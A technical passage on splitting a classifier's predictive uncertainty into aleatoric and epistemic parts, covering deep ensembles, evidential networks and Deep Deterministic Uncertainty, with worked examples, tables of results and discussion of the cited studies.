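$$1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\Big(1-\sum_k \big(p_k^{(m)}\big)^2\Big) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k\big(p_k^{(m)}-\bar p_k\big)^2 .$$

The epistemic term is the average squared distance between the members and their mean. For 0/1 loss, let $\hat y$ be the most probable class in the averaged prediction. Then

$$1-\max_k \bar p_k \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\Big(1-\max_k p_k^{(m)}\Big) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\Big(\max_k p_k^{(m)}-p_{\hat y}^{(m)}\Big).$$

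The table shows the three earlier examples and a fourth, each written as total = aleatoric + epistemic.

| Predictions of the two members | Entropy (bits) | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 = 0 + 1 | 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 = 0.47 + 0.53 | 0.5 = 0.18 + 0.32 | 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.4 |
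| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.81 = 0.72 + 0.09 | 0.375 = 0.33 + 0.045 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |

Under zero-one loss, an ensemble's total uncertainty is one minus the ordinary confidence score, which is the highest class probability after averaging over the members. A designer who rejects inputs by this score benefits from the ensemble's better predictions without having to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

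In the last row, the zero-one epistemic part is zero because both members give the first class the highest probability. The probabilities differ, but resolving that difference would not change the predicted class.

### When disagreement is a poor guide

The split relies on the ensemble members being a fair sample of what could be true, which their training doesn't guarantee. They may all make the same confident mistake on a novel input. If every member of a digit-classifying ensemble gives an image of a shoe the same 0.99 probability of being a 7, the epistemic uncertainty is zero and the total uncertainty is low.

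Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, counted how many different labels a five-member ensemble gave each image. The average was 1.05 for ordinary ImageNet photographs and only 1.23 for OpenImages photographs of classes not in ImageNet. The members shared all but their last two layers, so fully separate networks might disagree more.

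Disagreement can also be concentrated near the boundary between classes, where inputs are often ambiguous rather than novel. Suppose two members use a single feature $x$ and give class B the probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(x-b)}},$$

with $b=-0.5$ for one member and $b=0.5$ for the other. At $x=0$ they predict 0.12 and 0.88, so the mutual information is 0.47 bits. At $x=20$, far beyond any training example, both predict practically 1 and the mutual information is practically zero. A rule that rejects inputs with high epistemic uncertainty would withhold the borderline case and accept the novel one.

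Wimmer and colleagues observed the first half of this pattern in their rectangle experiment. As they made the test rectangles closer to square, the ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty increased, roughly as expected. With the Laplace approximation, most of the added uncertainty was epistemic, and the aleatoric part stayed almost unchanged.

A third problem is bias that all members share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, demonstrate this with a regression problem. The true curve oscillates quickly on the left, where the labels have almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where the labels are very noisy. Each network predicts a mean and a noise variance. Because regularization favours simple solutions, the ensemble did not learn the oscillations. On the left, its epistemic estimate was low and its aleatoric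 estimate was much too high.

The reason is that a network learns the noise variance from the squared gaps between its predictions and the labels. If the true mean is $f$, the prediction is $\hat f$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the expected squared gap is

$$\sigma^2 + (f-\hat f)^2 .$$

With a noise variance of 0.01 and a shared error of 0.5, the aleatoric estimate is 0.26 and the epistemic estimate is zero.

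The same thing can happen in classification. Suppose an image is certainly a 4, but every member gives 4 and 9 a probability of 0.5 each. The split gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. But under log loss, the Bayes risk is zero and the regret is 1 bit, so the uncertainty is actually all epistemic. Giving the epistemic part of the split more weight can't correct this, because that part is zero.

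Even without shared bias, an ordinary ensemble misses some of the uncertainty. Its members differ in their starting weights and the order of the examples, but they all learn from one dataset, so their disagreement does not show how the predictions would change with a different sample. To measure this, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. These networks varied more than the members of a ten-member ensemble. The ensemble's estimate was still too low when they trained each member on a randomly resampled copy of the data. They advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking separately for bias, for instance with held-out data.

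### Larger networks disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath found that ensembles of larger networks disagreed less, even though larger networks can fit the same data in more ways and would be expected to disagree more. They trained networks with two hidden layers at many combinations of width and training-set size, using both ten-member ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. On MNIST, the average epistemic estimate fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks with few training examples, where it should have been highest.

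When Fellaji and Pennerath used the CIFAR-10 estimates to detect images of house numbers, the AUROC in that region was below 0.5, so the novel images tended to get lower scores than the familiar ones. They could not explain why the same happened with narrow networks trained on many examples. Poor accuracy does not explain the low estimates in wide networks, since these were more accurate than narrow ones trained on the same data.

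Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network may act like an average of many smaller ones. Such averaging can hide disagreement. The four-member ensemble that split between 2 and 7 on the shoe has a mutual information of 1 bit. If each network that answers 2 is paired with one that answers 7, and each pair's average is treated as a single member, both members give 2 and 7 equal probability. The mutual information falls to zero and the aleatoric estimate becomes 1 bit, so the decomposition no longer distinguishes the shoe from the smudged digit.

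The mutual information across individual networks is the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them. Averaging each group's predictions first leaves out the second term. As the groups grow, their averages also converge, so the first term shrinks towards zero. Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, split into groups that ranged from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. Larger groups disagreed less about images of house numbers, and the AUROC for detecting those images fell modestly.

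It is less certain whether the same mechanism operates inside a single wide network. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide MNIST network, choosing parts that fitted the training data but differed from each other. Their disagreement came close to that of a real ensemble of wide networks. This result fits the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, does not prove it. The extracted ensemble's entropy was worse at detecting novel images than the original network's softmax entropy.

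A rejection rule can still work when the estimates of epistemic uncertainty shrink, as long as the inputs it should reject have the highest scores. In Kirsch's MNIST ensembles, the AUROC for detecting clothing images rose slightly with width, even though the mutual information fell. However, a threshold chosen for one network may be far too high for a wider one. A weight that balances aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty well may also stop working if the network's size changes.

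### Objections to entropy and mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues argue that entropy and mutual information are questionable measures of uncertainty, however good the ensemble's members are. They list properties that such measures should have and prove that these two lack several of them.

One property is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing. Suppose there are two classes, and we represent complete ignorance by treating every probability $\theta$ of the first class as equally likely. The total is 1 bit. The aleatoric part is

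$$\int_0^1 H(\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72,$$

which leaves only 0.28 bits for the epistemic part. Now suppose the learner knows that $\theta$ is either 0 or 1 but not which. This learner has ruled out every value in between, yet the epistemic part rises to its maximum of 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

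The epistemic part should also stay the same when all predictions shift by the same amount, but mutual information can change. If two members predict a class with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the mutual information is 0.03 bits. If they predict 0.8 and 1 instead, the gap is still 0.2, but the mutual information is 0.11 bits.

Wimmer and colleagues also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric part of zero, even for a fair coin. The aleatoric estimate depends on the learner's limited knowledge. When they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, this estimate fell in three of four cases, although the images were no less ambiguous.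 When training data are scarce, a high aleatoric estimate is therefore weak evidence that an input is ambiguous.

Several of the same researchers later proposed an alternative in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman et al., 2024). They measure the epistemic part by taking the variance of each class's probability across the members and adding up these variances. The sum equals the epistemic part under Brier loss. It does not change when all predictions shift equally, so it is 0.02 for both pairs of members in the last example. It still gives complete ignorance a lower value than the choice between 0 and 1, but Sale and colleagues point out that the requirement this violates is controversial.

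Mutual information is the expected regret under log loss, which is a good reason to drop that requirement for rejection. If $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, learning its value would reduce the expected log loss by one bit. If $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, learning it would reduce the loss by only 0.28 bits on average, because many of the possible values leave the label uncertain. A rule meant to limit regret should therefore give the first case the higher score, even though the learner knows less about $\theta$ in the second.

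The choice of measure can still change the order of rejection. Mutual information assigns more epistemic uncertainty to a pair of members that predict 0.8 and 1 than to a pair that predict 0.4 and 0.6, while Brier loss assigns both pairs the same amount. Zero-one loss reverses the order. Its epistemic part is 0 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second, because only the second pair disagrees about which class is more likely. On real images, the differences between some measures are small. Sale and colleagues used five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 to detect images of house numbers, and got an AUROC of 0.761 with the variances and 0.760 with mutual information.

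*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider family of measures based on two choices. The first is what makes the prediction, which can be one particular network, the ensemble average or a randomly chosen member. The second is which of the same three options stands in for the unknown true model. Mutual information compares a random member with the average, so it is always finite. Another measure compares all pairs of members, but it is infinite if one member gives zero probability to a class that another gives positive probability.

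A designer may deploy one network and use the others only to assess its uncertainty. Mutual information describes the whole ensemble, so it may be low even if the deployed network is the one member that disagrees. Schweighofer and colleagues found that, on familiar data, the uncertainty measure should match the model that makes the predictions.

Kirsch defends mutual information because it estimates how much the uncertainty would fall with more data. Bickford Smith and colleagues interpret it more narrowly. In their simulations, it was better at tracking how much a model would learn about its parameters from one more example than at tracking the long-run fall in uncertainty. That could explain why it works well for choosing which examples to label next, but it is not a reason to expect mutual information to work for rejection.

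### Disagreement as a detector of novel images

The usual argument for the epistemic estimate is that training does little to constrain the members' predictions far from the training data, so they should disagree most on novel inputs. Xia and Bouganis tested this on large photographs in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tried to detect images from nine other datasets, which ranged from ImageNet classes similar to the training ones to medical images and random noise.

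| Score | Mean AUROC over the nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.835 |
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.881 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.882 |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, which needs no ensemble. The gap was larger on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, where mutual information had an AUROC of 0.820 and a single network's entropy had 0.896. Adding mutual information to the average entropy, which gives the total uncertainty, made almost no difference overall.

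Xia and Bouganis explain that members can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. Suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for a familiar image, and (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) for a novel one. The total uncertainty is 1 bit for both images, but the mutual information is 0.53 bits for the familiar image and 0.03 bits for the novel one. On most of the novel datasets, each member spread its probability widely, so the members could not disagree much. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of novel images selected because a trained network classified them confidently, and mutual information was the best score on that dataset.

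The ensemble was still a better detector than a single network. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to the members making different detection errors, which partly cancel when averaged. If so, a designer can average any good detection score over the members. Xia and Bouganis averaged the *energy* score, $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which uses a network's outputs $z_k$ before softmax, and reached a mean AUROC of 0.902.

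Later results are more favourable to mutual information but do not overturn this comparison. Hofman and colleagues trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and tested them on three sets of novel images. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.856 to 0.872, compared with 0.758 to 0.776 for the zero-one epistemic part. It was also the best of the three epistemic measures with Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation. But the comparison did not include total or average entropy, which had beaten mutual information on ImageNet. Schweighofer and colleagues, who tested a broader set of measures, again report limitations of epistemic measures on novel data.

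Rubinstein and colleagues tried to make disagreement more useful by adding a loss term that encourages random pairs of members to make conflicting predictions on hard training images. In the version that best detected images of new classes, the five members gave an average of 4.11 different labels to an OpenImages photograph and 1.36 to an ImageNet photograph. Their detection score is the sum, over all classes, of the highest probability that any member gives to each class. It outperformed many other detectors.

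In the version that best detected blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, the members gave five different labels to practically every image, including ordinary ones, so the number of labels could not distinguish corrupted images from ordinary ones. The detection score still worked because it was slightly higher for corrupted images (4.16 for mild corruption and 4.46 for severe) than for ordinary photographs (3.98).

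## Splitting the uncertainty of an evidential network

An ensemble needs several networks, or several passes through one network, to produce a second-order distribution. An *evidential network* outputs the parameters of such a distribution in a single pass. For each input, it outputs one number per class, and these numbers act like counts of balls drawn from an urn. Someone who has drawn 49 red balls and 49 others has more evidence that half the balls are red than someone who has drawn one of each.

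Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, call these numbers *evidence*. For $K$ classes, their method works as follows:

1. The network outputs evidence $e_1, \dots, e_K$. A final layer that turns negative values into zero replaces the softmax.
2. Adding one to each gives $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. These are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over probability vectors.
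3. The sum $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$ measures the total amount of evidence. The larger $S$ is, the narrower the distribution.
4. The predicted probabilities are the mean of the distribution, $\hat p_k = \alpha_k / S$.
5. The epistemic estimate is $K/S$, also known as *vacuity*.

With no evidence, every $\alpha_k$ is 1, all probability vectors are equally likely and $K/S = 1$. If a digit classifier outputs evidence of 40 for one digit and none for the other nine, then $S = 50$, the predicted probability of that digit is $41/50 = 0.82$ and $K/S = 0.2$. Ideally, a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 would get plenty of evidence for both, and an image of a shoe would get none for any digit.

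### The aleatoric and epistemic parts

The entropy split also works here, because the definitions that Hofman and colleagues use apply to any second-order distribution. The total is the entropy of $\hat p$, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy over the Dirichlet distribution. If the parameters are whole numbers, the aleatoric part is

$$h(S) - \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{S}\, h(\alpha_k), \qquad h(n) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n .$$

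For other values, the digamma function $\psi(n+1)$ replaces $h(n)$. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the *nat*, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The epistemic part is again the mutual information.

With two classes and parameters (50, 50), the total is 0.693 nats. The aleatoric part is $h(100) - h(50) = 0.688$, which leaves about 0.005 for the epistemic part. With parameters (1, 1), the total is again 0.693, but the aleatoric part is $h(2) - h(1) = 0.500$ and the epistemic part is 0.193. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of output by whether one class dominates and whether the prediction is certain. The table has a two-class example of each.

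| Parameters | Kind of output | $K/S$ | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (99, 1) | One class dominates, much evidence | 0.02 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| (2, 1) | One class dominates, little evidence | 0.67 | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.137 |
| (50, 50) | Balanced, much evidence | 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| (1, 1) | Balanced, no evidence | 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

The last row matters for a rule that rejects inputs with a high epistemic part. Since every parameter is at least 1, a two-class network of this kind cannot output an epistemic part above 0.193 nats. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore accept every input, including those for which the network has no evidence. In an ensemble, the same quantity can reach 0.693, so a threshold chosen for an ensemble may be useless here. A rule that treats an input as ambiguous whenever its aleatoric part is larger than its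 epistemic part would also treat inputs with no evidence as ambiguous.

More classes make the imbalance worse. With ten classes and no evidence, the epistemic part is 0.37 out of a total of 2.30. With a thousand classes it is 0.42 out of 6.91, and it never exceeds 0.43 however many classes there are.

The 0.193 nats for two classes equal 0.28 bits, the expected regret under log loss when every probability is equally likely. But as Paplhám and colleagues note, mutual information equals the expected regret only for a Bayesian model, and an evidential network's output need not be a Bayesian posterior. Mutual information still ranks the outputs in the table correctly, since any threshold between 0.005 and 0.137 rejects the two with little or no evidence and accepts the two with much more. $K/S$ gives the same order over a wider range of values.

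### How the loss sets the amount of evidence

Training data contain labels but no evidence counts, so the loss has to determine $S$. Sensoy and colleagues use the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, which for a label vector $y$ equals

$$\sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k (1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}.$$

The first sum is the error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which is exactly the epistemic part under Brier loss. So the loss penalises epistemic uncertainty on every training example, and more evidence always lowers this penalty.

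A regulariser has the opposite effect. It removes the evidence for the correct class and measures the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the remaining distribution from the flat one, so only evidence for wrong classes adds to the penalty. The penalty's weight, $\beta$, rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data to keep the network from converging too early on an output of no evidence.

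Sensoy and colleagues write that they want the total evidence to shrink to zero for a training example that the network can't classify correctly. This mixes up the two kinds of uncertainty, because ambiguous inputs are among those that no network can classify reliably. Suppose an input is very common in the training data and has two equally likely labels. If the network outputs parameters $(a, a)$, the expected loss is

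$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2(2a+1)} + \beta\left(\ln a - 1 + \frac1a\right).$$

At $\beta = 1$ the minimum is at $a \approx 1.12$, so $K/S$ is 0.89, almost its value for complete ignorance. For an input that always has the same label, the regulariser has no effect on the correct class, and the loss keeps falling as the evidence grows. A perfectly trained network would then have a high $K/S$ on familiar ambiguous inputs and nearly zero on clear ones, as an aleatoric estimate should.

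At $\beta = 0.01$ the minimum moves to $a \approx 25$ and $K/S$ drops to 0.04. The *probly* library sets the regulariser's weight to 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

In the first experiments, Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1. An ordinary network confidently classified it as a 2 and then a 5, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply beyond about 50 degrees. Evidential networks also had higher entropy than dropout and ensembles on letters (after training on digits) and on CIFAR-10 classes left out of training. To compare the methods fairly, Sensoy and colleagues used the entropy of the mean prediction for all of them. This entropy measures total uncertainty, so these comparisons did not test whether $K/S$ isolates the epistemic part.

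### Prior Networks and Posterior Networks

The loss above doesn't constrain the network's output on inputs unlike the training data, so the evidence it assigns to an image of a shoe depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Two other families of evidential networks try to control the evidence on such inputs. *Prior Networks*, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, learn from examples of novel inputs. The training target for a familiar image is a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 101 or 1,001 for the correct class and 1 for the others, and for a novel image every parameter is 1 (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, 2024).

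The original version measured the distance to these targets with the "forward" KL divergence, which works poorly on ambiguous inputs. If half the copies of a smudged digit are labeled 4 and half are labeled 9, the target becomes a mixture of two narrow peaks at opposite corners. A single-peaked Dirichlet distribution can cover both only by spreading out, which looks like epistemic uncertainty. A later version swaps the divergence's two arguments, so the target becomes one narrow peak at the even split between 4 and 9.

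*Posterior Networks*, from Charpentier and colleagues (2020), need no novel examples. They estimate the density of each class in the space of the network's features and turn it into a count:

$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, p(z \mid k),$$

where $z$ is the input's feature vector, $N_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$ and $p(z \mid k)$ is the density of that class at $z$. Adding up over the classes gives $S = K + N p(z)$, with $N$ the size of the training set. A threshold on $K/S$ is therefore a threshold on the density $p(z)$. This is the distance rejection of Dubuisson and Masson, applied to learned features instead of raw measurements.

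In Shen and colleagues' tests on small photographs, neither novel examples nor density estimates gave a clear advantage over an evidential network without them. The Prior Network's results depended on the architecture and improved without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the signals inside a network. The Posterior Network's density model assigned high uncertainty to empty regions of a two-dimensional feature space, but the network mapped novel images to the same regions as familiar ones.

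### No correct answer to learn from

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that the problem lies in the whole approach of learning a second-order distribution, a distribution over probabilities, by minimising a loss. Log loss and Brier loss work for ordinary probabilities because the true probabilities minimise the expected loss. A second-order distribution has no true value to recover, since a coin's probability of heads is a fixed number and a distribution over it describes only what someone knows. Fitting that distribution directly would require a sample of probabilities, but the data contain only labels.

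Their first theorem concerns losses without a regulariser. For any convex loss, such as log loss or Brier loss, the average loss over a spread-out distribution is at least as high as the loss at its mean, so the loss is lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point. After one head and one tail, the best output is complete certainty that the coin is fair, the same as after 500 heads and 500 tails.

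A regulariser prevents this collapse but introduces an arbitrary amount of uncertainty. Suppose a coin has landed on side $k$ in $N_k$ of $N$ tosses. With log loss and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ on the whole distribution, the best parameters are

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\frac{N_k}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = K + \frac1\beta .$$

The learned $\alpha$ depends only on the proportions of heads and tails, not on the number of tosses. At $\beta = 1$, a fair coin gives (1.5, 1.5) after ten tosses or ten million. Bayesian updating from a flat prior instead gives $\alpha_k = 1 + N_k$, so $S$ grows with every toss. They differ because evidential training applies the prior once for each example rather than once for the whole dataset, as Bayesian updating does.

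Setting $\beta = 1/N$ would make the two agree. Bengs and colleagues consider letting the weight fall with the sample size, but object that someone outside the network would then control its uncertainty. Real data also has no obvious $N$, since most inputs occur only once and the relevant count is the number of similar examples the network has seen.

Bengs and colleagues also ran a simulation with squared error, measuring the entropy of the best second-order distribution on a scale from 0 to 9.97 bits. With $\beta = 0.00001$, the entropy was zero after ten tosses. With $\beta = 10$, it was 9.96 after ten tosses and still 4.87 after 100,000. This shows how much the weight $\beta$ matters, but it is weaker evidence that the uncertainty never disappears. For weights of 0.1 and above, the entropy fell steadily with more tosses and depended almost entirely on $N/\beta$, as one would expect if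 the penalty counted once for the whole dataset.

Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of two further theorems in the paper, about regularisers that are too strong or too weak. The proofs set the entropy of a single point to zero, but for a continuous distribution it is minus infinity. With the correct value, the theorem about weak regularisers fails, while the one about strong regularisers becomes stronger, since the uncertainty remains for every positive regularisation weight.

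### Comparing evidential networks with retrained ones

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proposed a standard for judging the second-order distribution. They draw a new training set, train an ordinary network on it, record its prediction at $x$, and repeat many times. The predictions form the *reference distribution*, and an evidential network trained on a single dataset should output a distribution close to it.

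In a two-class experiment, the probability of the positive class was $0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with training inputs between 0 and 0.5. The reference came from training on 100 new datasets of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples each. The evidential network's 95% band was almost a line without a regulariser. Adding one widened the band, but it was still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Varying the regulariser's weight from 0 to 0.5 hardly changed the distance.

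Jürgens and colleagues explain that the regulariser fixes the total epistemic uncertainty the network outputs over the training examples, which they call an "uncertainty budget". The regulariser's weight sets this budget, and nothing ties the budget to how much the predictions would vary with new data.

Some evidential methods compute the loss from the mean prediction alone instead of averaging it over the distribution. Distributions with parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) have the same mean, so this loss is the same for both. Across 40 runs on the same dataset, with only the starting weights changed, the parameters varied widely.

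The reference is a demanding but imperfect standard. It depends on the network and the training method, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty. Its spread also misses any error that all the retrained networks share, a bias that Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated for ensembles. But a method that fails to reproduce this spread in a one-dimensional problem is unlikely to give trustworthy values on photographs.

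Shen and colleagues extended the coin formula to classifiers. For a large group of evidential methods with log loss, including later Prior Networks, the loss is lowest when

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\, p(k \mid x)$$

at every familiar input, where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true label probability. With $\beta = 0.01$ and two classes, a perfectly ambiguous input gets (51, 51) and a perfectly clear one gets (101, 1). Both have $S = 102$, however many examples the network has seen. (With squared error the target is also fixed, but has no simple formula.)

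The aleatoric part is also wrong. It should be zero for an input whose label is certain, but the formula gives (101, 1) at $\beta = 0.01$, which has an aleatoric part of 0.05 nats, and (2, 1) at $\beta = 1$, which has an aleatoric part of 0.5 nats.

The experimental results matched the theory. As Shen and colleagues enlarged the training set, test accuracy rose but the average mutual information stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with $\beta$ although the images were the same.

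### Replies and repairs

Defenders of evidential networks mostly accept these results but dispute their importance. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty in regions with little evidence as intentional, a result of the flat prior and the regulariser. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, concedes that its training does not converge on an appropriate second-order distribution. It repeats the advice to treat the output as a useful heuristic, and relies on an entropy regulariser and on stopping training before the distribution collapses to a point.

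Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, offer a more theoretical defence. They show that evidential training is a form of generalised Bayesian updating in which each label counts as $1/\beta$ observations instead of one. They also show that for large $S$ the mutual information is approximately

$$\frac{K-1}{2S}.$$

For (50, 50) this gives 0.005, in line with the exact value. $K/S$ is nearly proportional to the mutual information when evidence is plentiful, which justifies using it as a simpler score. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure goes to zero with unlimited data. They say the score measures "distributional uncertainty", the spread of label probabilities for one fixed network, and leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights. This makes the theory consistent, but it still gives designers no estimate of what more training data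 would improve.

Their framework also lets the designer adjust the strength of the prior. The standard method adds 1 to the evidence for each class, or $K$ in total. Liu and colleagues mention a proposal to fix the total added at a small constant, such as 2. With ten classes and no evidence, each parameter is then 0.2 rather than 1, and the epistemic part rises from 0.37 to 1.09 nats. This would help a rule that thresholds the epistemic part, but the increase comes entirely from the choice of prior.

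Other researchers change the method. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) reports that standard evidential networks can assign massive evidence to random noise, and derives a new training objective from approximate Bayesian inference. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the uncertainty from evidential networks can increase with more data. It starts from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing ignorance, and uses a Dirichlet distribution only to approximate the result. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a test of "epistemic calibration", because researchers have few principled ways to check whether a second-order distribution reflects the true degree of uncertainty.

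The most direct answer to the objections is to give the network a meaningful distribution to learn. Shen and colleagues trained 100 ordinary networks, each on a random 80% of the training data, and then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network's epistemic estimate fell steadily as the training set grew. It was also among the best at detecting novel images, with the clearest gains on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The final network needs only one pass per input, but training it takes more computation than training an ensemble of five networks.

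### A poor estimate can still rank inputs

To detect novel inputs, a network only has to assign them higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential networks often do well on the task even though their uncertainty values have no quantitative meaning. If training pushes $S$ towards $K + 1/\beta$ on familiar inputs and the network outputs less evidence elsewhere, then $K/S$ separates novel inputs from familiar ones.

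Shen and colleagues therefore regard evidential networks as detectors of novel inputs rather than estimators of uncertainty. If the parameters are exponentials of the network's outputs, $-\log S$ is exactly the energy score that Xia and Bouganis averaged over an ensemble. Detection on CIFAR-10 improved as the weight fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, because a smaller weight sets a higher target for $S$ on familiar images. Shen and colleagues also replaced the evidential loss with a simple squared error that pulls the logarithms of the parameters towards similar targets. Detection was about as good, so the networks' success at detecting novel inputs does not depend on the theory of evidence.

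The same ranking works poorly among familiar inputs. If $S$ is the same for all of them, it can't distinguish those where the model has learned too little and has high regret. The mutual information still differs slightly because of ambiguity, at 0.0049 nats for (51, 51) and 0.0041 for (101, 1). Ambiguous inputs may even receive nearly as little evidence as novel ones when the original regulariser of Sensoy and colleagues is at full weight.

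A designer who uses an evidential network for rejection should therefore choose the threshold from the ranking of scores rather than a fixed number of nats, for example by setting it to reject 5% of familiar inputs held out from training. The threshold then adjusts to the weight, the prior and the number of classes. Inspecting the rejected inputs is also a quick check on the split, because if most of them are ambiguous, the supposed epistemic score is partly measuring aleatoric uncertainty.

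## Using a separate estimator for each kind of uncertainty

Ensembles and evidential networks both produce a second-order distribution and then split its total uncertainty into two parts, so an error in the distribution can make both parts wrong. A designer can instead measure ambiguity and novelty with two unrelated tools, usually the softmax entropy of a single network for ambiguity and the density of the training data around the input for novelty. The density is estimated from the network's *features*, the few hundred numbers that its last layer receives, because raw images have too many pixels for a simple density model.

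### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

The best-known method of this kind is Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2021 and published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Train one softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, two design choices that keep its features informative (more on these below).
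2. Run the training images through the finished network once and record the features $z$ of each.
3. For each class $c$, compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of its features, and its share $\pi_c$ of the training images. This gives one Gaussian per class.
4. For a new input, compute the density $q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$.
5. If the density is low, treat the input as novel. If it is high, read the softmax entropy, and treat the input as ambiguous when that is high.

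Mukhoti and colleagues set the density threshold so that 99% of the training inputs have a density above it. This method requires no examples of novel inputs.

For the two bell curves from the first section, centred at 0 and 4 with width 1, the rule's 99% threshold is a density of about 0.013 if the classes are equally common.

| Input | Entropy (bits) | Density | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0.004 | 0.199 | Accept |
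| $x = 2$ | 1 | 0.054 | Ambiguous |
| $x = 20$ | practically 0 | practically 0 | Novel |

DDU applies Dubuisson and Masson's two tests to learned features. It keeps feature density and entropy separate, unlike a Posterior Network, which turns feature density into evidence.

The density test comes first because a novel input such as the shoe has no true label probabilities for the entropy to estimate. Even when an input has such probabilities, the entropy can be misleading if the input is far from the data. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) describes a simulation with known label probabilities and a fine-tuned pretrained model. The model's entropy reached its maximum both at a point where the classes mix and at a distant point where the true aleatoric uncertainty was zero.

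Neither score flags a familiar input that the network confidently misclassifies, because the density is high and the entropy is low. If the network has wrongly learned to split its probability between 4 and 9 for a clear image of a 4, DDU treats the image as ambiguous, as a biased ensemble would.

The method uses the softmax layer for class probabilities, although it would be simpler to compute them from the Gaussians with Bayes' rule. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that the parameters that best describe the density are in general not the ones that give the best label probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussians classified images almost as accurately as the softmax layer (95.88% against 95.97%), but their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 4.12 percentage points instead of 2.23. Keeping the softmax layer also lets a designer recalibrate the probabilities later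 without changing the density.

### The Dirty-MNIST experiment

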